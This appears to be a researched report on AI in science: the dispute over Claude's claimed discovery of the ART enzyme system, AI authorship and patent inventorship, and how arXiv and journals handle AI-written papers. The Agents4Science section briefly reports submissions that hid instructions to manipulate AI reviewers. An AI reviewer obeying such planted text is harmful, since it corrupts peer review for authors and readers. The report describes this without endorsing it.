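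Anthropic's scientists also found that phages copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. The phage probably uses these RNAs, since it makes so much of them. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the RNAs, and they don't know what ART does for the phage.

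### "The easy part"

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding ART "autonomously", with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might become a new way to edit genes.

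Lucas Harrington, a biologist who co-founded a CRISPR company, replied in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. He thinks the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, adds that Harrington wanted AI companies to set a high standard now, so that people would appreciate it when an AI really did find a new biological mechanism.

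Other biologists were divided. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the preprint before the announcement and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents' use of their own judgement was a real change, but said most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

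Whether the agents worked alone is a separate question. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) calls the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own, even though it may have no use. On that view, how much people helped matters a great deal. *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) compares the company's statements. Anthropic said its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

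The technical report seems the most useful of these accounts. It suggests that agents spotted the repeats unaided and people then decided what to do about them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin stressed the human role, noting that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said that such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts orchestrate them. The exact first prompt would show how much the experts had told Claude about where to look. The other 18 reports would also help in judging the agents, because an agent that flags one interesting system among 18 false alarms is less impressive than one that is usually right.

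### Mario Rodríguez Mestre's claim

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the *New York Times* that his team already knew about the pattern. The Irish Times reprint of the story, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), adds that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

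Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) describes researchers who say they have studied the same structures since that year. But Bot Mutiny quotes Mestre as saying only that the team had been "aware of these repeats more than one year ago". The difference matters because Anthropic's claim covers only the repeats and the partner gene, and it says earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Still, a year or more would put Mestre's team well ahead of the Anthropic group, which formed in spring 2026. Mestre told CNN that the two teams' results were "essentially the same finding".

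Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system that was similar in some ways.

Mestre's more serious worry was that Anthropic had used his chats to train later models. His team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he kept drafts of his dissertation in a private account. Tristan Buckmaster had the same worry about OpenAI and his Navier–Stokes drafts. By October, Mestre was more cautious. Recul reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. He now thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He has stopped using Claude anyway.

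Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's in Buckmaster's case, but outsiders cannot check it either. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train models on the chats of users who agree, so it would help to know Mestre's account type and settings.

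The search records partly support Anthropic. Yoon and colleagues write that the transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA itself. They also report finding signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes independent discovery quite believable, since any careful reader could see the repeats. But something in the training data could still have made the agent more likely to look at these enzymes. As with Navier–Stokes, an unusual detail that appeared only in the agent's report and Mestre's unpublished drafts would be stronger evidence of a leak.

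Penadés and Mestre each saw an AI produce a result that they had not yet published. Mestre read about his in a company's announcement. But Penadés was delighted, as he had chosen to run the test, the AI's answer confirmed his work, and everyone knew that he had got there first.

Anthropic posted its preprint on the server bioRxiv on 11 October. As of 16 October, according to Recul, nobody had worked out what ART does or shown that it can edit genes. Anthropic's laboratory has also published the first three-dimensional structure of a "vault" particle from a prokaryotic cell (one without a nucleus). This time Anthropic wrote that Claude "helped at each step", which is much harder to object to.

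### Four tests

Critics in these disputes mostly asked whether a finding was new, whether it had a known function or use, whether experiments had confirmed it, and who had chosen the research question.

| Case | New? | Function or use known? | Confirmed by experiment? | Who chose the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | Many close variants of known crystals | Rarely | For 736 crystals in the paper | People |
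| A-Lab | Not according to Leeman and colleagues | Not part of the aim | Partly, with disputed X-ray analysis | People |
| AI co-scientist | The parts were in print, the last step was not | Yes, it explained how DNA spreads | Yes, by Penadés beforehand | Penadés |
| Claude and ART | In print, apparently; to specialists, disputed | No | The RNAs, but not the enzyme's activity | People chose the enzyme family, agents chose what to pursue |

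Novelty caused the most trouble, partly because people used the word in different ways. A finding can be new to the model, new in print, or new to everyone. Anthropic's reply to Mestre is about whether the finding was new in print, and scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first. But Anthropic also said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats, and unpublished drafts could show that someone else noticed them earlier.

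A finding can also be new only in its details. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) objects on these grounds to an earlier claim that a language model trained on genomes had designed novel phages. It compares the model to one that studies 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, is prompted with the poem's opening, and then produces a poem about a man and an albatross. Cheetham and Seshadri made much the same complaint about GNoME. Scientists need some line between a variant and a new thing, but biologists and chemists draw it in different places, often only after seeing the result.

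Experiments are the easiest of the four tests to agree on. A month before the ART announcement, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that Claude had designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. A protein either binds to its target or it doesn't, so scientists have less room to disagree about what the result means.

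Who chose the problem matters much more for deciding how much of a result to credit to the AI than for deciding whether it is a discovery. In all of these cases, people decided what kind of thing to look for. Claude's agents had the most freedom, since nobody told them to look for repeats.

### Do people have to pass the same tests?

Scientists demand experiments from each other. In July 2023, a South Korean team claimed that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the result and had largely rejected it within a month. Scientists gave similar scrutiny to a much less dramatic claim by the A-Lab team.

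Scientists have been less strict about whether a finding's function must be known before it counts as a discovery. Anthropic compares ART with CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as an odd repeat. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987 and wrote that they did not know their function. Researchers realised only in 2005 that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, and an experiment in 2007 showed that CRISPR protects bacteria. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier shared a Nobel Prize in 2020 for turning the system into a tool, but biologists still say that Ishino's team discovered the repeats. Retrons, another family of bacterial systems with a reverse transcriptase, are even more similar to ART. Biologists found the first signs of them in 1984 and showed only in 2020 that they defend bacteria against phages.

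By this standard, an unexplained pattern can be a discovery, as long as nobody confuses finding the pattern with finding out what it does. Harrington's demand for a mechanism is stricter than the standard biologists applied to Ishino, and a defender of Anthropic could call it boundary work. But Anthropic, unlike Ishino's team, announced a possible revolution in gene editing, and so brought some of the extra scrutiny on itself. If a doctoral student had found the ART repeats, the result would probably have been a paper that a few specialists read, and hardly anyone would have asked whether it counted as a discovery.

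Searches by people can also require much work after the first step. In 2025, MIT News described how Zhang's team looked for new programmable systems by starting from the part of a CRISPR protein that holds its RNA guide. That search led to a family of proteins that use RNA to find DNA, and the team showed that some of them could cut chosen DNA in human cells. Zhang's team had chosen the feature to search for, whereas Claude's agent noticed one that nobody had specified. But Zhang's team finished with a working mechanism, which Anthropic does not yet have.

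People, too, often get credit for discoveries without choosing the question. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, noticed an unexplained signal on the paper charts from a radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed for other work. The signal came from the first known pulsar, a spinning star that sends out regular pulses. Hewish shared the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1974 and Bell Burnell did not, which many astronomers still think was unfair. They give a lot of weight to spotting the anomaly, which is what Claude's agent did.

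In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman argue that a discovery depends on successfully crossing a gap in what is known, not on the mental abilities of whoever crosses it. They reject the kind of view they call cognitivist, which holds that a discoverer needs capacities such as competence, awareness of one's own thinking, or broad understanding, and that AI systems lack them. On such a view, Bell Burnell differs from a machine because she understood what she was looking at. On Duede and Friedman's account, an agent could discover the ART repeats without knowing what they were for, just as Ishino's team did with the CRISPR repeats in 1987.

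## Can an AI system be an author or an inventor?

Anyone who agrees with Duede and Friedman that a machine can make a discovery still has to decide whose name goes on the paper. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author since the 1980s. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad after his first machine, an AT&T 3B1, because "shalosh" and "ekhad" are Hebrew for "three" and "one".

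Papers credited to the computer, Ekhad, have appeared in respectable publications. Ekhad's web page, which refers to Zeilberger as "my beloved master", lists papers in the *Journal of Difference Equations and Applications* and in a London Mathematical Society volume. *Doron Zeilberger's Articles* lists another, from 2020, in the *Mathematical Intelligencer*.

Ekhad and Zeilberger (2024), in *How to Answer Questions of the Type*, took up a puzzle by Daniel Litt. Someone flips a fair coin 100 times. Alice scores a point whenever a head follows a head, and Bob scores a point whenever a tail follows a head. Bob is more likely to win, although their average scores are equal. Ekhad, a computer, handled this puzzle and much more general ones by running an algorithm that Zeilberger had helped to invent and could explain. Editors who printed Ekhad's name therefore took little risk.

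### Why journals refused ChatGPT

Journal editors were less willing to accept ChatGPT as an author. In January 2023, two months after its release, Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) reported that at least four articles had credited it as a co-author. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, objected that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work", and that a language model cannot effectively be held accountable. Holden Thorp, her counterpart at *Science*, said his journals would not allow an AI author, and that using AI-generated text without proper citation could count as plagiarism. Mind Matters (2023) quotes both editors.

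*Nature*, *Science* and the publisher Elsevier quickly changed their rules. On 13 February the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position. COPE (2023) reasons that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The American Mathematical Society has since adopted this statement (*Use of Artificial Intelligence*), and the Leiden Declaration also reserves credit for people.

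The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) criticized publishers for focusing on whether ChatGPT could be an author, a question few people had asked. Some of the ChatGPT papers seemed to be experiments to test the limits of authorship, and not many researchers wanted to share credit with a chatbot. The criticism was fair in 2023, when the urgent question was whether authors could use ChatGPT to help them write, but it is less fair now that AI agents do work that would make a person the main author.

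Medical journals have the most detailed rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under the current wording of its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should not list or cite an AI as an author. They should name the tool they used and explain what they used it for.

### A proof that no one can explain

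ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions that an author must meet. The committee wrote them with people in mind, and people who fall short have usually done too little, like a laboratory head who raised the money but never read the paper. A different problem would arise if a company's AI agents produced a long proof that nobody could follow, including the employee who gave them the problem.

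| Condition | The AI agents | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| Make a substantial contribution to the design of the work or the analysis | Yes | Perhaps, if choosing and setting up the problem is enough |
| Draft the paper or review its intellectual content critically | Yes | No, because they cannot follow the argument |
| Approve the final version | They can write that they approve, but nobody can hold them to it | Yes |
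| Agree to be accountable for accuracy and integrity | No | They can promise, but would need a model or outside experts to keep the promise |

Strictly, neither qualifies as an author, so this paper would have no authors. The committee tells journals that people who meet only some of the conditions belong in the acknowledgements.

Large human collaborations don't have quite the same problem as the agents' proof, in which nobody is responsible for individual lemmas. No physicist or geneticist on a paper with a thousand authors understands all of it, but ICMJE expects each author to know which colleague is responsible for which part.

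Mathematicians face the same difficulty under their own norms. AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, describes the traditional rule as requiring authors to understand the argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group did not try to extend this rule to proofs that nobody understands. It recommended an independent repository in which each proof would have a permanent identifier and a record of changes, and ideally readers could comment. Mathematicians could then cite and correct a proof that has no author in the traditional sense.

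Lean can check the steps of a proof, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the rest of the paper. According to Harvard CMSA, participants in the October summit at Harvard held that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces the authors' responsibility. They also said that where roles are unclear, the authors should together understand a paper "at a granular level".

### How the companies sign their results

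OpenAI has credited its models without quite making them authors. On 1 August 2026 it published a 249-page document with ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The abstract attributes the work to "an internal OpenAI model", while the data files accompanying the Lean proofs call it Astra, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that, according to OpenAI, the system generated the mathematical arguments and people helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

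Within days, experts were accusing the company of research misconduct, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Such an accusation shows why journals want a named person who can be held accountable. COPE holds authors liable for any breach of publication ethics, and a university can investigate a professor, but nobody can discipline Astra, so only the company or its staff can answer the charge.

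The byline on OpenAI's post about its October release is "OpenAI". A company meets COPE's conditions better than a model does, since it can sign a licence, declare a financial interest and correct a mistake. Leech and colleagues report that, besides the three papers it withdrew, OpenAI had repaired 14 others by 10 October, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. Correcting papers is a real form of accountability, but a company can't give a seminar. ICMJE also allows a group name on a paper only if the authors identify the individuals who take responsibility.

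Anthropic put only its employees' names on the ART preprint, and Google's researchers likewise put their own names on the paper about their AI co-scientist. In a physics project described in OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula about gluons (the particles that hold quarks together), another model proved it, and the human authors verified it. That check allowed them to meet the usual conditions for authorship. The people who signed the ART preprint also did enough of the work to be listed, but readers could not tell from the byline how much Claude had done.

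### Name the machine, or disclose it?

The most practical argument for naming an AI as an author is that a ban encourages people to hide what the AI did. Agents4Science, a conference for AI authors, makes this argument in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). If only people can take credit, researchers have an incentive to describe an agent's idea as their own, and nobody can then study how well agents do science.

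*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2025) makes a philosophical objection to the ban. It accepts that an AI cannot answer for a paper but disputes COPE's assumption that an author must be able to. Journals publish papers by scientists who died before the work appeared, and a dead author can't investigate an error either. The comparison is limited, because a dead author usually has living coauthors, and had understood the work and risked their reputation on it.

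There are also practical reasons not to list an AI model as an author. Companies retire their models after a few years, so a reader who finds a mistake years later may be unable to ask the model about it. Putting a model's name on thousands of papers would also advertise the company that owns it.

The usual alternative is to disclose the use of AI. ICMJE asks authors to describe it in the cover letter and in the paper, under acknowledgements if AI helped with the writing and under methods if it collected or analysed data or made figures. This gives readers most of the information a byline would, without implying that the machine can answer questions. But authors still have an incentive to hide AI use if readers think less of those who admit it, and experiments can measure whether readers do. A vague disclosure is also nearly useless, because "we used an AI model in this work" could refer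 to a spelling check or to the entire proof.

### A conference with AI first authors

James Zou of Stanford University and four colleagues tried the opposite rule at Agents4Science, an online conference they held on 22 October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI as its first author, and the AI had to have done much of the planning, research and writing. People could be co-authors. More than 1,800 people registered. The organisers describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

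The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 of them as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253, and a human expert also reviewed the 79 with the best scores. They accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions. One accepted paper simulated a job market with AI models as the workers and employers, and an economics professor who reviewed it thought its results were well supported.

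The human co-authors had to estimate how much the AI did at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four grades, from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). People tended to contribute more at the earlier stages and leave the analysis and writing to the AI.

Papers with a D at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human help. But 14.9% is only about seven papers, so the difference could well be due to chance. The share of papers in which the AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

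The references were a clearer problem. The organisers' software searched the web for every work cited in the submissions, and only 111 papers (44%) had references that could all be found. Some of the missing works may exist, but the co-authors themselves complained of invented references. An author is supposed to catch such mistakes, but here the first author had probably made them, and the people who could have caught them let them through.

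The AI reviewers found some genuine faults, such as a paper whose abstract contradicted its results, but their scores differed. On a scale of 1 to 6, Gemini's scores averaged 4.23 and GPT-5's averaged 2.30. Gemini's were much further from the human experts' scores. Gemini rated one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper showed only the best results. Two submissions contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

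Reactions to the conference were mixed. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025), a participant said that "you have to be really careful when working with AI". Science Media Centre Spain (2025) collected reactions from experts. David Powers, a computer scientist, called the conference an interesting experiment, while another expert thought it "less a glimpse of the future than a satire of the present". The organisers' report lists five human authors and no AI.

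Bianchi and colleagues want journals to adopt a checklist like theirs. It would be more informative than a sentence in the acknowledgements, but the percentages are hard to interpret. A person who spends five minutes suggesting the decisive idea and then leaves an AI agent to work for a week may have contributed 1% of the effort but most of the originality.

The Harvard participants suggest borrowing instead from laboratory sciences, where papers often specify who did each task, such as investigation, analysis, validation and writing. Authors could also list what the AI system did for each task, which would show whether any person had validated the result. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) agree in *AI and Mathematical Research* that papers should make human contributions as transparent as possible. They also point out that mathematicians can now use AI to publish correct results they don't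 understand, so a publication alone is no longer good evidence of competence. Hiring committees would then have to ask candidates to explain their papers, which many already do.

### DABUS and the patent courts

Patent offices face a similar question when an AI system designs something useful. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, forced courts to answer it by applying for patents in several countries and naming DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor instead of himself.

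The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) turned Thaler down in April 2020. He also lost in court. In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a natural person, according to Justia's summary of *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. The court expressly did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help.

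Thaler came closer to winning in Britain. One of the three Court of Appeal judges, Colin Birss, would have allowed the patents because Thaler had honestly named what he believed was the inventor, according to Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*. But the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him on 20 December 2023. The court's press summary of *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) explains that under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a person, and anyone else who wants the patent must get the right to it from the inventor.

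Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The judges replied that an invention is not a physical thing that can pass to a machine's owner this way. They did not decide whether the law should protect inventions by autonomous machines, or whether DABUS had invented anything. The patent office had accepted Thaler's word that it had.

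### How much must a person contribute?

Few applicants want to name a machine. They would rather name themselves, so in practice the important question is how much of the inventing they can leave to AI. USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) required a person to make a "significant contribution" to every claim in the patent, using a test that courts had developed for disputes between human co-inventors. It gave examiners some principles for applying the test:

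- Giving an AI system a problem is not enough, but writing a prompt that draws out a particular solution may be.
- Recognising that the system's output is an invention is not necessarily enough, but improving the output, or sometimes testing it in a successful experiment, may be.
- Designing or training a system to solve a specific problem may be enough, but merely owning or supervising one is not.

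On 28 November 2025, under a new director, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) withdrew all of its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment. The test for co-inventors now applies only between people, because a machine cannot be a co-inventor. A person who works alone with an AI must meet the ordinary standard of "conception", which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

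The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see this as a change of administration rather than law. They compare it to sports officials applying the same rules with a different emphasis, in this case one more favourable to granting patents.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, then applies for a patent on the one it suggests. Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist would have trouble qualifying as the inventor unless the prompt or later experiments contributed something significant. The 2025 text could be read as even stricter, since the chemist had only a goal before the model answered. But the chemist can describe the molecule precisely after reading the answer, and the patent office says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools. The office also presumes that the inventors named on an application are the true ones. An examiner would therefore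 probably accept the chemist as the inventor, and a court would consider the question only if a competitor challenged the patent.

### Similar answers, different reasons

Journals exclude AI systems as authors because readers need someone who can answer for a paper after it appears. Patent law depends more on who had the idea, because the patent belongs to that person unless they transfer it. An inventor doesn't have to defend the invention for years or even understand why it works. In 2024 the Patent Office conceded that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a person did them. It excluded AI systems as inventors because of the statute's wording, and added the policy argument that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity.

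The two rules could therefore diverge. COPE or ICMJE could let journals name AI systems as authors by revising a few paragraphs, while recognizing AI inventors would require a new statute. Better models would not necessarily change either rule. A company that guaranteed to investigate and correct every error in its model's papers would meet much of the journals' objection, but it would not address the patent courts' objection.

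The consequences also differ when no person qualifies as the author or inventor. A proof without an author can still go into a repository, where mathematicians can use it. An invention without a human inventor cannot get a patent, so competitors can generally copy it once the details are public. This gives a drug company whose model finds a valuable molecule a strong financial reason to look for an employee who can claim to have invented it.

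## How have archives, journals and conferences handled the volume of AI-written papers?

Journals that refuse to list an AI as an author still have to handle papers written with its help. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post work before peer review on arXiv, an online archive. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two.

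The biologist Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category have risen more than sixfold in two years. But the economics blogger paulgp finds that the number of new economics papers on arXiv grew by only 19% a year between 2024 and 2026, up from 14% in the two years before. One journal has received 42% more submissions since ChatGPT's launch, and the writing has become worse, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), which cites Forbes.

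### Cheap to write, expensive to judge

AI makes a plausible paper much quicker to write, but a referee still has to work out whether it is right. Suppose a weak paper has a 5% chance of getting into a journal. If each one takes 60 hours to write, an author spends an average of 1,200 hours per acceptance, which is rarely worth it. If AI cuts the writing to 10 hours, the average falls to 200 hours, and more people will try.

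Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers a month, 30 of them good, and its referees spent eight hours on each, or 800 hours in all. With AI, it receives 200 papers a month, 40 of them good. The referees still have 800 hours, so they can read only half the papers. If the editors can't tell which half to send them, the referees will see about 20 of the good ones. The journal then publishes fewer good papers than before, even though scientists are writing more of them.

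In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers "industrial pollution" and expect human attention to "lose the race to separate signal from noise". Their argument fits journals better than that release, because OpenAI put the papers in its own repository, so no editor had to find referees for them.

In practice, editors don't choose papers at random. They look for quick signs of quality, and careful writing used to be one of them.

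### More papers, and a broken signal

The best measurements come from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers studied 2.1 million papers from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv and the social science archive SSRN, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the words in the two versions, and used the differences to estimate whether later abstracts had been written with AI.

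The researchers counted a scientist as an AI adopter from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted. They compared each adopter's output before and after that point with that of similar scientists who had not adopted AI. They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway. Adoption was associated with a 36% increase in output on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

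This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. A scientist who writes more papers has more abstracts that the detector might flag, so a busy period can look like the effect of adopting AI. Abstracts are also an unreliable guide to the rest of a paper. The detector company unslop (2026) describes one paper that scored under 20% on its abstract and over 70% on its main text. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and report that they still found the increase with other detection methods and thresholds. Their data end before much stronger models arrived, so the effect is probably larger today.

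They also measured how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word. More complex papers were more likely to have reached a journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

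Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Some reviewers may instead have disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT, but either way, editors can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of care. The researchers worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and institution.

### Invented references and AI-written reviews

Machine-learning conferences have to deal with AI-written reviews as well as AI-written papers. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, a company that sells an AI-text detector, scanned about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It judged 21% of the reviews to be entirely AI-written, compared with about 1% of the papers. ICLR already required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI, and had warned that it might reject the papers of people who broke its rules.

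In January 2026 another detector company, GPTZero, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers that the NeurIPS conference had accepted for its December meeting. The organisers replied, correctly, that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. The papers were only about 1% of those accepted, but several reviewers had read each one without catching the problem. Invented references are better evidence than a detector's score because anyone can check whether a reference exists.

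### arXiv's four rules

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards but do not referee them. Gault (2026) describes how the archive has added one restriction after another to protect the moderators' time.

| Date | Rule | Who is most likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Computer scientists must have review articles and position papers accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them | Authors of good surveys, who must wait |
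| 21 January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one, and a university email address is no longer enough | Newcomers with few contacts |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension | Careless authors and their co-authors |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once | Productive laboratories |

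*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first of these rules. In a passage quoted by HKUST Library, arXiv said it adopted the rule because AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research.

arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" before it suspends an author, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Examples include citations to papers that do not exist, or a chatbot's instruction, left in the text, to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the one-year suspension, arXiv may require the author's next few submissions to have passed peer review elsewhere. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) liked the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. An author can also easily avoid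 suspension by checking the references and deleting the chatbot's comments, though this makes a bad paper slightly more work to produce.

The October cap is the most controversial rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. Avasthi replies that arXiv should have targeted those authors. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a group that mass-produces papers can take turns submitting them, while a laboratory that finishes three papers at once has to wait. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which could discourage people from posting unusual work.

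Avasthi would rather have machines do more of the moderating, and have papers handled faster if they come with their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. This would suit laboratories that keep good records. But AI agents can generate plausible data and code, so these materials may not stay hard to fake for long.

### Disclosure and mathematics journals

The share of mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) examined all 152 papers posted in two fields during one week in September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported other uses such as language editing, 6 reported using none, and 85 did not mention AI use.

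De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, wrote to every paper's authors to ask for an AI statement or suggest a better one. When he published the results, he had received 33 replies, some of them written by an AI. Several authors promised to add a statement. He had planned to continue for a second week but found it too much work. Springer, which publishes many mathematics journals, has told the editors of one of them that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

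Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that all journals and conferences should require detailed statements of AI use. He discloses his own use, even that he asked GPT-5.6 Sol for words he "could only recall from definition". De Bie recommends naming the model and the theorems or lemmas it worked on. A referee with eight hours for a review could then concentrate on any lemma that no person had worked out by hand.

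Disclosure can direct a referee's attention, but it is a poor way to screen papers. An editor who treats disclosed AI use as a warning sign mostly penalises honest authors. In astronomy, one analysis of word frequencies suggests that AI helped with more than half of recent papers, while very few authors declared it. Such estimates depend on a guess about how often the same words would have appeared without AI. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026) reports from experience as a journal editor that authors who declare AI use tend to understate it.

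Mathematics journals could also require a formal proof, which would leave referees to check the formal statement and decide whether the theorem is worth publishing. AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, so this requirement would be better at keeping out incorrect papers than uninteresting ones.

In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes a separate website where mathematicians would discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. This would keep the results out of journals' queues, but the site would need time from the same mathematicians who review for journals.

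### Who benefits from AI writing?

Scientists who find it hardest to write in English have the most to lose from strict rules on AI writing. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions who adopted AI increased their output by 43% on arXiv and about 89% on each of the other two archives. For adopters with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, also conclude from 21 million abstracts that AI helps scientists who struggle with English to publish in the language. They add that the dense vocabulary AI uses may make science harder for the public to read.

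*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) argues that journals should judge papers on their scholarship rather than on whether AI helped write them. Its analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles suggests that AI-assisted writing is not simply a sign of poor work. But the articles come from PubMed, an index of mostly published medical research, so they provide little evidence about the papers that editors rejected.

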